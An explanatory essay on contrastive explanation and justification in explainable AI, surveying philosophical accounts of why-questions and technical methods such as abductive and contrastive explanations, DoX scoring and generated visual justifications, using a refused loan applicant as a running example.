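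Van Fraassen used the relevance relation to deal with the flagpole problem. In his story, a man builds a tower exactly high enough for its shadow to reach, at every sunset, the terrace where he first declared his love to a woman. Van Fraassen argued that in this context the shadow does explain the height. A defender of the causal view can reply that the man's *wish* for such a shadow, which came before the tower, explains the height. Either way, someone who asks why this tower is so high is asking Dennett's "what for?", which nobody can answer from the laws of optics alone.

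### Lipton's difference condition

Peter Lipton, another philosopher of science, proposed that an answer to "Why *P* rather than *Q*?" must cite a causal difference between the fact *P* and the non-occurrence of the foil *Q*. An answer meets this *difference condition* by citing a cause of *P* that has no corresponding event in the history of *Q*'s not happening.

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, illustrates this with a program that identifies insects and spiders from a table of features. A bee has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes, but no stinger and only two wings. All five features help to explain why the program labelled a picture "bee", but only the stinger and the wings explain why it chose "bee" rather than "fly". Someone who knew only the number of wings in the picture could still answer the contrastive question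 satisfactorily.

The philosopher Dennis Temple had objected that the contrastive question "Why *P* rather than *Q*?" just means "Why *P* and not *Q*?", an ordinary why-question about a longer statement. Lipton replied that an answer to the longer question would have to explain both why *P* happened and why *Q* didn't. The bee example supports him, since the number of wings alone doesn't explain the label "bee".

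Lewis's condition differs slightly from Lipton's. Lewis compares what happened with a *hypothetical* history in which the foil came about, whereas Lipton looks only at actual histories. For example, Lewis asked why he visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, and answered that Monash University had invited him. The invitation is part of the history of his visit to Melbourne and presumably would not have been part of the history of a visit to Oxford.

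Applying Lewis's condition to the loan requires working out how an approval could have come about. The program approves three of the eight combinations of facts: a low income alone, a short history alone, and none of the three. Either a low income or a short history could therefore have been part of the causal history of an approval, but not both together. The program's finding that *both* held separates this refusal from every possible approval.

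### Types of contrast, and questions without a foil

Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber distinguished four types of explanatory question. The applicant could ask any of them:

| Type | The applicant's question |
|---|---|
| Plain fact | Why did you refuse me? |
| P-contrast (between properties) | Why did you refuse me rather than approve me? |
| O-contrast (between objects) | Why did you refuse me, but approve my neighbour? |
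| T-contrast (between times) | Why did you refuse me today, but approve me last year? |

The foil in a P-contrast never happened, whereas in the other two contrasts both events happened, in different cases or at different times. *Contrastive Explanation* uses the philosopher Petri Ylikoski's word *surrogate* for the second event in such a pair, and calls questions about these pairs *bi-factual*. The two events can even involve different programs. For example, if the lender changed its rule between last year and today, that change may fully answer the T-contrast question.

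People ask bi-factual questions about AI systems. Miller cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which some intensive care clinicians using a diagnostic system wanted to see past patients with similar symptoms but not necessarily the same diagnosis. He knew of no earlier work in explainable AI that dealt with such questions.

Unlike Lipton and most others in this tradition, Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has a foil. They think people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them, and plain-fact questions when they are curious about how a fact fits into the world. An answer to a plain-fact question should trace an unbroken causal chain over time.

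One could treat a plain "Why *P*?" as "Why *P* rather than not-*P*?", but Lipton himself argued that a complete answer to that would have to give all the causes of *P*. Both sides therefore agree that a question without a specific foil calls for a long answer, and they disagree only about whether people really ask such questions. Miller thinks they don't, and says that research indicates people ask only for contrastive explanations. Some of his evidence supports a weaker claim. For example, Brian Lim and Anind Dey found in user studies that "Why not?" questions were *common*, but people may ask other kinds too.

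If every why-question has a foil, a system that receives a plain "why?" should try to find it, either by asking the user or by guessing. Miller suggests guessing from what would normally have happened, or even from the user's gestures and eye movements. Lipton argues that a sensible contrast needs a fact and a foil with largely similar histories, which can also guide the guess. But if Van Bouwel and Weber are right that some why-questions have no foil, a system that always supplies one will sometimes give a short answer to someone who wanted a full one.

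### Kitcher and Salmon's objection

Van Fraassen's theory places no limits on the relevance relation. In 1987 the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued that this is fatal. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Take any two true statements, *A* and *P*.
2. Make *P* the topic, and form a contrast class from *P* and some false statements.
3. Since any relation may serve as the relevance relation, choose one that holds between *A* and this topic with this contrast class.
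4. The topic is now true, the other members of the class are false, and *A* is both true and relevant, so every requirement holds.
5. Therefore *A* answers the question of why *P* is true.

Since *A* and *P* could be any truths, any truth can explain any other. Kitcher and Salmon gave the example of an astrologer who asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963. The alternatives in the contrast class are that he died on another day of that year or survived it. The relevance relation is astral influence, and the answer is a true description of the positions of the stars and planets when Kennedy was born. Kitcher and Salmon also argued that van Fraassen's standards for grading answers don't exclude such cases.

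The argument is valid, so a reply has to reject the third step by limiting the relevance relation. Van Fraassen could appeal to his book's claim that a scientific explanation draws its information from science and that people evaluate it using scientific theories. No accepted theory includes astral influence, so the astrologer's answer isn't a scientific explanation. This deals with the example, but it relies on the sciences, rather than the theory of questions, to separate good answers from bad ones. Kitcher and Salmon concluded that van Fraassen had given a theory of the *pragmatics* of explanation, that is, of how context affects which question someone is asking, and had not shown that explanation itself is a pragmatic matter.

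Another possible limit is the questioner's purpose. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, give five true answers to "Why is that car red?":

- It reflects light with wavelengths of about 625 to 740 nanometres.
- Someone painted it red.
- No one painted it blue.
- Red is its owner's favourite colour.
- The dealer had only red cars when the owner bought it.

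A physics class and a workshop that repaints red cars blue would need different answers to the question of why a car is red. On one account, a reason counts as an explanation only if it is relevant to the purpose of the question, helps the hearer act in a more informed way, and is at least approximately true. A bank that tells a refused applicant "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" fails this test, much like a parent who tells a child "Because I said so".

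A requirement about purpose alone doesn't exclude astrology, because somebody who consults an astrologer wants to hear about the planets. The requirement about informed action does better, since a horoscope doesn't help anyone act in a more informed way, whatever its readers believe. But to check whether an answer meets that requirement, we have to know what would happen if people acted on it, which is a causal question.

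The simplest limit on the relevance relation is to require that the answer cite a cause, as Lipton's condition does. Some such limit seems necessary for automated decisions, because a lender free to choose the relation could tell an applicant anything true about her file and call it an explanation.

### Rival or complement to the causal definition

With that limit in place, the two definitions are compatible. The question specifies what is to be explained and the foil, and the causal account determines which answers are correct. In *Contrastive Explanation*, Miller combines them by starting with Halpern's 2015 definition of an actual cause and defining a *contrastive cause* as a pair of events. For a bi-factual question, one event must be part of an actual cause of what happened in the first case, the other must be part of an actual cause of what happened in the second, and the same variables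 must have different values in the two events. For a question with a hypothetical foil, the second event must be part of a cause of the foil in some situation that the model allows but that did not occur. He notes that one could replace Halpern's definition of cause with another without changing the rest.

The definitions still differ in what they include. Lewis's includes the lender's electricity supply, which no applicant is likely to ask about, while only the why-question definition includes a count of the combinations that the rule refuses. Van Fraassen also intended his theory as a rival to the causal definition. He held that explanation is a relation between a theory, a fact and a context, with no additional causal component. A builder can use his structure for questions without accepting this view, and this seems the best way to apply his theory to individual decisions.

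### Logic-based answers to "why?" and "why not?"

Researchers in logic-based explainability have turned both kinds of question into exact definitions. They represent a classifier as a set of logical formulas and use automated reasoning programs to prove things about it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define two kinds of explanation:

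- An *abductive explanation* answers "why?". It is a minimal set of features whose actual values guarantee the output, whatever values the other features take.
- A *contrastive explanation* answers "why not?". It is a minimal set of features such that the output can change if those features may take other values and all the others keep theirs.

In symbols, let κ(*x*) be the decision on an application *x*, and let *v* be the actual application. A set of features *Y* guarantees the decision if

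κ(*x*) = κ(*v*) for every *x* that agrees with *v* on *Y*

and a set *N* can change it if

κ(*x*) ≠ κ(*v*) for some *x* that agrees with *v* on everything outside *N*.

An explanation is *minimal* if no smaller part of it has the same property. *Logic-Based Explainability* (Marques-Silva, 2024) extends both definitions to programs that output numbers by treating two outputs as the same if they differ by no more than a chosen amount.

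For the refused applicant, the abductive explanations are {*D*} (her default) and {*L*, *S*} (her low income and short history). The contrastive explanations are {*D*, *L*} and {*D*, *S*}.

These are the same sets as Kelly and Chockler's sufficient and necessary explanations for this case, but the definitions differ for images. An abductive explanation must keep the label whatever values the other pixels take, not only when they are masked. The small patch in the "ladybug" picture was not an abductive explanation, because the label changed to "eft" as more pixels appeared. The stronger guarantee usually needs more features, and Marques-Silva acknowledges that the resulting explanations can be too large for people to understand. One remedy he describes is to accept a set that makes the output very probable.

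A simple procedure finds one abductive explanation, though each check can require a lot of computation. The procedure starts with every feature fixed, then releases one feature at a time and checks whether the output could now change. If it could, the procedure fixes that feature again; otherwise it leaves the feature free. If it tries *L*, then *S*, then *D*, it releases the first two, because the default still guarantees refusal, and ends with {*D*}. If it tries *D* first, it releases the default and ends with {*L*, *S*}. Both explanations are correct, and the one the applicant sees depends on the order in which the features are tried.

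Abductive and contrastive explanations determine each other. A set *hits* a collection of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them, and it is a *minimal hitting set* if no proper subset of it does. Ignatiev and colleagues prove that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa.

In the loan example, a set that hits both {*D*} and {*L*, *S*} needs *D* and one of the other two, which gives {*D*, *L*} and {*D*, *S*}. To hit both of those, *D* alone is enough, and so are *L* and *S* together. This works because a change can reverse the refusal only if it disturbs every set of facts that guarantees it. As long as one of those sets is intact, the program still refuses. Once a change disturbs all of them, the remaining facts don't settle the decision, so some values of the released features lead to an approval.

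This duality comes from diagnosis, as *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) also notes. Raymond Reiter proved the underlying result in 1987 for faulty systems like Bertossi's circuit. In the loan example, the applicant's three facts, together with the rule, contradict the false assumption that the program approved her. The abductive explanations are the minimal sets of facts that produce this contradiction, and the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets whose removal resolves it.

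Changing a single feature can therefore change the output exactly when that feature belongs to every abductive explanation. No fact belongs to both {*D*} and {*L*, *S*}, which confirms that no single improvement would have helped the applicant.

Ignatiev and colleagues tested their method by training an ensemble of decision trees on each of six data sets and computing all the abductive and contrastive explanations for every case. The Lending data had an average of 1.8 abductive and 2.0 contrastive explanations per case, while the German credit data had 59.2 and 66.8. A person in the German credit data who asks "why?" could therefore receive dozens of different answers, all complete and correct, and someone would still have to choose among them. The contrastive explanations were smaller, averaging 1.4 to 3.6 features across the data sets, compared with 1.9 to 7.5 for the abductive ones. The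 researchers suggest that users may prefer contrastive explanations for this reason, but they did not ask any users.

They also trained a classifier to tell real handwritten digits from fakes generated by another program. For a real "6", they found many pixels near the edge of the image where changing just one could change the classification. The fakes often had a few grey pixels there, and real digits rarely did, so the classifier had learned to rely on a flaw in the fakes. In this case, the answer to a "why not?" question exposed something people would want to know about the classifier.

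These definitions have two limits. First, the "why not?" in the duality means "why not any other output?" If the lender's program could also refer applications to an officer, a change that satisfied the definition might lead to a referral when the applicant had asked why the loan wasn't approved. Ignatiev and colleagues can compute explanations for a named foil, but the duality doesn't cover those explanations. Second, the definitions don't ensure faithfulness because, like ReX, they use only inputs and outputs. {*D*} counts as an explanation even though the program never read the default. It shows that the default guaranteed the refusal, but not what caused the refusal.

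### The approved neighbour

Suppose the applicant asks, "Why was I refused when my neighbour, whose only problem was a short history, was approved?" This is an O-contrast. She and her neighbour both have a short history, so that can't explain why the decisions differed. They differ in income and in whether they have defaulted.

A logic-based "why not?" explanation gives {*D*, *L*} and {*D*, *S*} without using the neighbour. Only the comparison with the neighbour picks out {*D*, *L*}. Geibinger (2025), in *Why This and Not That*, makes a related distinction between explanations of the form "Had *H* been true, it would have been the case that *Q*" and answers to "Why *P*, but not *Q*?", and places the work of Ignatiev and colleagues in the first group.

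The philosopher Germund Hesslow proposed a test for comparisons like this, using the example of a barn that caught fire when other barns didn't. A cause explains the difference if this barn would not have burned without it and the other barns would have burned with it. A dropped cigarette passes the test, but oxygen doesn't, because the other barns also had oxygen.

Neither the low income nor the default passes Hesslow's test alone. Either one would have led to a refusal for the neighbour, but removing only one of them wouldn't have got the applicant her loan. The two pass together. But the default and the short history also pass together, since the applicant would have got her loan without them. Lipton's condition rules out that combination because the neighbour has a short history too.

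The answer changes again if the model includes the order of the checks. In the lender's program, the default was not an actual cause of the refusal, so by Miller's definition the only contrast among the three facts is the applicant's low income against her neighbour's higher one. If the program had checked the default first, the default would have been the only contrast. The comparison narrows the candidates to *L* and *D*, and the causal model determines which of them is the answer.

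But the faithful answer could mislead her. "Your income is low and your neighbour's isn't" correctly describes why the program treated them differently, but a better-paid job wouldn't get her the loan while the default remained. To learn what she would have to change, she needs to ask for the "why not?" explanation, {*D*, *L*}.

### Scoring explanations by the questions they answer

Sovrano and Vitali (2021) argue in *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* that "why?" should have no special status, because people who get one answer often have another question. In their example, a customer who learns that a bank refused her because of too many credit inquiries may want to know how to reduce them, or which types count. They take their theory from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, who defines an explanation as an answer to any kind of question, given with the intention of making another person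 understand. Explaining therefore depends on the speaker's intention, as promising does.

An intention is hard to program, so Sovrano and Vitali replace it with something they can count. If someone asks "How are you doing?", they say, "I am good" is an answer but not an explanation. "I am happy because I just got a paper accepted" is an explanation, because it also answers further questions such as "why?". They therefore measure how explainable a subject is from a text by how well the text answers a fixed list of basic questions about it, including *what*, *why*, *how*, *who*, *when* and *where*. They call the result the *Degree of Explainability*, or DoX. Their program computes it in four steps:

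1. It splits the text into short clauses and finds the clauses that concern each aspect of the subject, such as "angina" or "stroke".
2. It combines each aspect with each basic question, to get questions such as "What is angina?"
3. A language model converts clauses and questions into lists of numbers, and the program scores each clause by how similar its numbers are to those of the question. It ignores scores below a threshold (0.15 in their experiments) and clauses that repeat others.
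4. It adds up the scores for each question and averages them over all the aspects and basic questions.

So the average DoX is

sum of all the scores / (number of aspects × number of basic questions)

and it can exceed 1, because several clauses can contribute to the same question. A sentence about getting an article into a journal scores 0 as an explanation of heart disease. "Angina happens when some part of your heart does not get enough oxygen" scores 0.29, and does best on questions about causes and effects.

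Sovrano and Vitali tested the measure on two systems. One used a neural network to decide on loans and a tool called CEM to list the factors that would have to change for a different decision. The other predicted heart disease and used TreeSHAP, a tool that estimates how much each input contributed. They used two language models to score each system's text with and without the explanation tool's output.

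| Language model | Loans: decision only | Loans: with explanation | Heart disease: prediction only | Heart disease: with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 0.46 | 1.52 | 0.53 | 1.49 |
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 0.23 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 0.84 |

The scores roughly tripled in every case. This was an easy test, as Sovrano and Vitali admit, because it compared an explanation with none. The list of aspects made the test even easier, because for the loan system it included "the factors to consider for changing the result". CEM's output is about those factors, so deleting it was bound to lower the score.

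The scores for individual questions raise a more serious doubt. Adding CEM's output to the loan decision raised the MiniLM score for "why?" from 0.46 to 1.53, but it raised the score for "where?" almost as much, from 0.44 to 1.46. A list of factors that affect a loan decision contains little information about where anything is. With the other language model, "why?" came seventh out of eight basic questions, behind "where?" and "who?". The measure seems to detect whether a text is about the right subject much more than whether it answers a particular question.

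Sovrano and Vitali then used two earlier user studies, with more than 190 participants, for a harder test of whether people do better when the DoX is higher. Participants had answered multiple-choice quizzes after using different versions of the explanations. Sovrano and Vitali report statistically significant results (*p* < 0.01) and conclude that the measure is robust in several scenarios. This is better evidence than the first experiment because it concerns what people could do with the explanations.

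Neither experiment tests whether the explanations were faithful. Sovrano and Vitali treat truth separately and assume the text is correct before scoring it. A letter telling the applicant that the program refused her because of her default could therefore score about as well as one that cited her low income and short history.

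## Justification, or showing that a decision is right

Attributing the refusal to the applicant's earlier default in the letter would misreport what the program did. The default might still be a good reason for the refusal, since people who have failed to repay one loan may well fail to repay another. Whether citing it is a satisfactory answer depends on what the applicant was asking.

### Two kinds of why-question

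In 1965 Hempel distinguished two kinds of why-question. People ask an *explanation-seeking* question to learn why something is the case, and a *reason-seeking* question to learn why anyone should believe that it is. The surveyor's colleague asked the second kind about the height of the flagpole.

Hempel thought that an explanation of an event also gives grounds for believing that the event happened, but that grounds for a belief need not explain anything. On his deductive model, an explanation shows that the event was bound to happen, so anyone who accepts the explanation has grounds for believing that it did.

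Some automated outputs are claims and others are acts, and they are justified differently. When a program labels a photograph "grebe", someone who asks for a reason wants evidence that the bird is a grebe. A loan applicant who has been refused may doubt that the lender should have refused her. Evidence that she is unlikely to repay answers that doubt only if she also accepts that lenders may turn away people who are unlikely to repay. Justifying a refusal, unlike justifying a label, therefore requires a premise about how lenders may treat people.

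### Normative and motivating reasons

Philosophers of action make a similar distinction. A *normative reason* is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A *motivating reason* is the consideration that actually moved someone to act, whether or not it was a good one. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) apply this distinction to automated decisions in *Justifiability and AI*. They hold that explanations need motivating reasons, while justifications need only normative ones.

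Suppose a human loan officer refuses the application because he dislikes the applicant's accent, and her file happens to record a default. The default is a normative reason for refusing her, but it wasn't *his* reason. Suppose instead that she hasn't defaulted, but he opens somebody else's file by mistake and refuses her because he thinks she has. He then has a motivating reason, but no fact about her corresponds to it.

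In 1963 the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that, of all the reasons a person has for an action, the one they acted on is the one that caused it. Many philosophers at the time thought that giving a person's reasons made the action intelligible without citing its causes. Davidson agreed that a reason has to make the action intelligible, which it does by combining something the person wants with a belief about how to get it. For example, someone flips a switch because she wants light and believes that the switch will provide it. But a person can have such a reason and perform the action without acting *for* that reason. Davidson held that causation makes the difference, and challenged his opponents to say what else "because" could mean in such an explanation.

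A desire and a belief can cause what someone does without being the reason they did it, as Davidson himself later pointed out. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and believes that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the fall, but he didn't let go for that reason. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, calls the view of reasons as causes standard, but notes that philosophers have challenged it.

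Suppose that people with a prior default repay less often than others. The applicant's default is then a normative reason for refusing them. Even if we say that programs have reasons, by Davidson's test the default can't have been this program's motivating reason, because the program never read it. A letter citing the default would soundly justify the refusal, but it would not faithfully report how the program reached its decision.

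A faithful account of the refusal can also reveal that the lender had no good ground for the test it applied. This would happen if the lender's own records showed that people with low incomes and short histories repay as reliably as anyone else. Somebody looking only for good grounds for the refusal would find the default and stop there, without noticing the bad test.

### Rule traces and reconstructed arguments

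Builders of expert systems ran into this gap in the 1970s. MYCIN, a Stanford University program that advised doctors on bacterial infections, stored its medical knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. When MYCIN asked for a fact about the patient, the doctor could type "WHY" to see the rule it was trying to apply. Typing "HOW" showed the rules behind a conclusion. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reports that MYCIN could also handle questions of the form "Why didn't you conclude Y?"

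These answers were almost guaranteed to be faithful, since MYCIN printed the rules it was running, but they were often poor justifications. William Clancey, who worked on the program, gave the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could print this rule but had no information about the reason for it, which is that the drug binds to growing bones and teeth and discolours them. The people who wrote the rule knew the reason but left it out because the program could give the right advice without it.

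By the mid-1980s, according to Mueller and colleagues, researchers had accepted that summarising a system's inner workings doesn't always explain or justify its advice. Johanna Moore and William Swartout called the belief that it does the "recap-as-explanation myth".

Swartout had already tried to supply the missing knowledge in 1983 with XPLAIN, which he tested on advice about digitalis, a heart drug that is dangerous in slightly too large a dose. He gave XPLAIN a set of medical facts and a set of general methods, and it generated the advice program from them. One fact was that digitalis and high blood calcium both make the heart's rhythm less stable. One method was to lower the dose when a patient has any condition that makes the drug more dangerous. XPLAIN recorded the facts and methods behind each step, so if a doctor asked why the program needed the patient's calcium level, it could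 give the medical reason as well as the rule.

XPLAIN's justifications were therefore faithful to how the program came to contain its rules, but not to its run on a particular patient. A lender could similarly record the repayment figures that led it to add each test to its program, and log the tests that the program ran on each application. It could then tell an applicant which test she failed and which repayment figures support that test.

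In 1992, by contrast, Michael Wick and William Thompson deliberately separated the explanation from the reasoning. They observed that human experts explaining a solution rarely retrace their own steps, false starts included, but build a tidier argument from the evidence to the answer they already have. Wick and Thompson's program, Rex (unrelated to the image tool ReX), worked the same way. It was a second expert system with its own knowledge, which took the first system's conclusion and some of the evidence, and looked for a convincing argument from that evidence to the conclusion. One of their examples was the diagnosis of a damaged concrete dam.

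Wick and Thompson distinguished several purposes of explanation, including *verification*, for people who need to check the system, and *ratification*, for people who need to be satisfied that its conclusion is credible. A reconstructed argument suits ratification much better, and is nearly useless for verification because it may contain steps the first system never took. Given the loan refusal and the applicant's file, a program like Rex could well base its argument on the applicant's default, which supports the refusal with one fact instead of two.

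### Biran and Cotton's definition

Biran and Cotton brought the distinction into machine learning in a 2017 survey. A justification in their sense only has to show why a decision is good, so people can justify the output of a system whose workings nobody understands.

A justification can also be a faithful report of how a decision was made. Suppose a lender's program refused an applicant because of her low income and short credit history. If the lender tells her this and shows that people in that position often fail to repay, its explanation both reports why the program refused her and justifies the refusal.

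The definition leaves "good" undefined. Refusing a loan could be good because the applicant would not have repaid it, because the evidence suggested that she wouldn't, because the refusal follows the lender's policy, or because the policy is fair. A decision can meet one of these standards and fail another. For example, the evidence may support refusing somebody who would have repaid in full. In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli deals with this by requiring only that an explanation let people judge whether a decision meets standards they already know, such as those of prudent lending, fair sentencing or competent chess.

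If explaining a decision means showing that it is right, then strictly speaking nobody can explain a bad decision. A program that justifies every output will therefore sometimes produce an argument for a mistake.

### Sentences about birds

Hendricks, Akata and colleagues (2016), in *Generating Visual Explanations*, built a program that justifies the species name a classifier gives to a photograph. They illustrate the difference between introspection and justification with the western grebe, a water bird. "This is a Western Grebe because filter 2 has a high activation" is introspection, since it refers to a part of the classifier, while "This is a Western Grebe because it has red eyes" is a justification. They chose to produce justifications because these would be more useful to people who don't know how computer vision works.

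They also separate explanations from descriptions and definitions. A *description* depends only on the picture. "A large bird with a white neck and black back in the water" describes the grebe, but it would also fit a Laysan albatross. A *definition* depends only on the species, so it may mention a feature that this particular bird lacks. An *explanation* has to mention features that are visible in the picture and set the species apart.

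The system works in two stages. A classifier that is right about 84% of the time converts the picture into 8,192 numbers and predicts a species. A second network takes the numbers and the species name, and writes a sentence one word at a time. Its training combines two goals. The first, the *relevance loss*, is

−(1/*N*) × the sum of log *p*(next word | words so far, picture, species)

over every word of *N* sentences that people wrote about the training pictures. It is small when the network gives a high probability to the words people actually used. (The published formula lacks the minus sign, which it needs because the training minimises the total.)

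This teaches the network to write like the people who described the birds, but they often mentioned features that many species share. So Hendricks and colleagues added a *discriminative reward*. They trained another classifier to guess the species from a sentence without seeing the picture, and set

reward = *p*(species | sentence)

The training then minimises

relevance loss − λ × expected reward

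where λ sets how much the reward counts. The reward applies to the whole sentence because a single phrase may not identify anything. Several species are black and several have red eyes, but "an all black bird with a bright red eye" points to the bronzed cowbird.

Ordinary training methods can't use this reward directly. They rely on small changes in the network producing small changes in the score, and picking one word instead of another is not a small change. Hendricks and colleagues got around this with a method called REINFORCE, which uses the fact that

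gradient of the expected reward = expected value of (reward × gradient of log *p*(sentence))

In practice the program writes a sentence, gets a reward for it, and adjusts the network to make that sentence more likely, with a bigger adjustment for a bigger reward.

The pictures came from a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 North American species, with five sentences describing each photograph. Hendricks and colleagues stress that the people who wrote the sentences were describing birds and hadn't been asked to explain a classification. The classifier that supplied the reward predicted the right species for only 22% of human sentences it hadn't seen before. Chance would give 0.5%, but the result still suggests that many of the sentences don't identify the bird.

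They compared the full program with four simpler ones. In the table, similarity is CIDEr, a standard score for how closely a sentence matches what people wrote about the same picture. The species rank is the right species' position among the 200 when the researchers compared the sentence with human sentences about each species. The last column is the average rank, out of five, that two experienced birdwatchers gave each program's sentences for 91 pictures.

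| Program | Picture | Species | Reward | Similarity | Species rank | Birdwatchers' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | no | yes | no | 43.8 | 15.8 | 2.92 |
| Description | yes | no | no | 42.0 | 24.4 | 3.11 |
| Explanation without reward | yes | yes | no | 44.7 | 17.7 | 2.97 |
| Explanation without species | yes | no | yes | 51.9 | 19.8 | 3.22 |
| Full explanation | yes | yes | yes | 56.7 | 13.1 | 2.78 |

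The full program came first on every measure, with substantial gains in similarity and species rank, but the birdwatchers preferred it only slightly. They gave its sentences an average rank of 2.78, where random ranking would have given every program an average of 3. They ranked the definition program second, though it was not given the picture. (The paper's text puts the description program second, but its figures put that program fourth.) The definition program mentioned a red spot on the head for every downy woodpecker, including one whose photograph showed no such spot.

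Even the good results concern only whether the sentence picks out the right bird. The sentence writer receives numbers from inside the classifier, but neither part of its training compares the sentence with what the classifier did. The training rewards it for naming features typical of the species, whether or not they mattered to the classifier. If a classifier recognised grebes by the water around them, "It has a red eye" would still earn just as high a reward, and a truthful sentence about the water might earn less, because water surrounds plenty of other species.

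One of the paper's experiments shows how much the species name affects the program's explanations. Hendricks and colleagues gave the program photographs with deliberately wrong labels. When they labelled a cliff swallow as a painted bunting, a colourful species, the program wrote that the bird had a red belly and a blue head, although those colours were not in the photograph. If a classifier made the same mistake, the program would presumably justify it in the same way.

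The loan refusal gives a similar result. If the reward for a sentence is the probability of refusal given that sentence alone, and all eight combinations of facts are equally likely, then "The applicant has a low income" earns 3/4. "The applicant has a low income and a short history" and "The applicant has a default" each earn 1. Both of these last two sentences are true of her file, so a sentence writer with this reward would have no reason to prefer the faithful one. Mueller and colleagues warn in general terms that the line between describing things in the world and explaining how an AI system classified them is blurry.

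### Pointing to the evidence

*Attentive Explanations* (Park, Hendricks and colleagues, 2016) dealt with one weakness of the bird program by collecting sentences that people had written as explanations. The VQA-X dataset covers questions about pictures, such as "Can these people arrest someone?" Annotators completed the answer with a clause after "because" ("they are Vancouver police"). The ACT-X dataset has about 18,000 pictures of 397 activities, and annotators completed the sentence "I can tell the person is doing (action) because".

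Park and colleagues' system also points to parts of the picture, using *attention*, a set of weights that determines how much each part contributes to the next calculation. The system divides the picture into a grid of 14 by 14 cells and computes one map of weights when it answers the question. It then computes a second map, which also depends on the answer, and writes the justification from the parts where this map has the highest weights. They describe the text as a justification, which may not reflect how the system decided, and the maps as introspective.

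For 250 pictures from each set, three people compared the program's sentence with a human one without knowing which was which. At least two of the three judged the program's sentence at least as good as the human one for 33.6% of the VQA-X pictures and 26.4% of the ACT-X pictures. When Park and colleagues trained the same program on ordinary descriptions, the figures fell to 24.0% and 18.0%. Without the second map, the figure for activities (ACT-X) fell to 17.6%, but the figure for questions (VQA-X) was slightly higher, at 34.4%.

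Other results are less encouraging. On VQA-X, 29.7% of the program's explanations for new pictures were exact copies of explanations from its training data, compared with 0.7% on ACT-X. Park and colleagues suspect this was because VQA-X had only one human explanation for each training question. The program also produced justifications for wrong answers. When it wrongly answered that a swimming bear was eating, it added, "Because it is hungry and likes food". This sounds like a reason but refers to nothing visible in the picture. Sometimes a bad justification was useful. When the program answered "no" to "Should we stop?", its explanation that "the light is green" revealed that it had probably mistaken a red light for a green one.

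Park and colleagues tested the pointing by asking people to mark the parts of 500 pictures from each set that best justified the answer. They then measured how closely each map matched the people's markings, on a scale where 1 means that both rank the cells in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated.

| Map | VQA-X | ACT-X |
|---|---|---|
| Used to decide the answer | 0.23 | 0.04 |
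| Used to write the justification | 0.31 | 0.37 |

For activities, the system justified its answers using roughly the parts of the picture that people pointed to, but it reached those answers using other parts. On a second measure, its deciding map matched the human maps less closely than a map that weighted the whole picture evenly. Park and colleagues conclude that the deciding map may help with debugging but isn't the best way to show people evidence they would agree with. The results seem to support the stronger conclusion that, on ACT-X, the more plausible map was the worse guide to the decision. Their design is useful because it gives users both maps, so they can notice the difference.

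In 2018 Hendricks and several of the same colleagues acknowledged that programs of this kind mention features typical of a class even when the picture doesn't show them. They added a *critic*, which checks each phrase against the regions of the picture and ranks sentences higher when all their phrases match. This makes the sentences describe the bird more accurately, but still doesn't connect them to the classifier's computation. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace reported in 2019 that in text classifiers they could often find very different attention weights that gave nearly the same output, and concluded that attention is not explanation. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that this depends on one's definition of explanation.

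### Whether a justification has to be faithful

Zerilli argues that an explanation is often enough for somebody to assess an automated decision if it describes the system in terms of something like beliefs and goals, and lets people predict what the system will do much better than chance. The first condition comes from Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent. It is far easier to predict a chess program by assuming that it is trying to win than by following the current through its circuits.

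Zerilli argues partly from parity between humans and machines. When a town council bans tall buildings, people want to know the two or three considerations that weighed with most councillors, not to see scans of their brains. Zerilli sees no reason to demand more from a machine that takes over a human official's role. Such an explanation may be highly idealised as long as it tracks what the system does. It can also give people what they need to object. If a tool for predicting crime linked high risk to a prisoner's Hispanic heritage and to a sibling's conviction for union picketing, knowing those two links would be enough to challenge its score in court.

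Zerilli accepts that we must know whether the factors in an explanation were "in fact operative". He thinks prediction can establish this, because the right factors are those from which we could predict the same outcome if events happened again. The loan refusal is a counterexample, since we could predict it with certainty from the default, which played no part in it. This matters to an applicant who wants to check that the program tested her income correctly, though it may not matter to someone who only wants to judge whether the lender should have refused.

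Babic and colleagues also defend justification, but they reject the usual ways of explaining black-box systems. They criticise LIME, a tool that fits a simple linear model around one decision. If a bank's program refuses Steve a loan, LIME produces a linear model that would also have refused him, and someone uses its numbers to tell him, for instance, that a higher income would have got him the loan. Another applicant, Stacey, would get a different linear model, because a straight line can match a curve only near one point. Babic and colleagues call the result a rationalisation. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, Babic compared it at a 2022 conference to a court clerk saying that a judge denied a prisoner parole because of the prisoner's orange shirt.

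They propose asking instead whether the system is reliable and whether the benefits and harms of using it have an acceptable ethical justification. They point out that people trust paracetamol because they trust the trials and the agencies behind it, even though no one fully understands how it works. Understanding a system isn't enough to make people trust it, either. A perfectly transparent program could allocate donated organs by fair criteria but cut a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car, and nobody who understood it would trust it.

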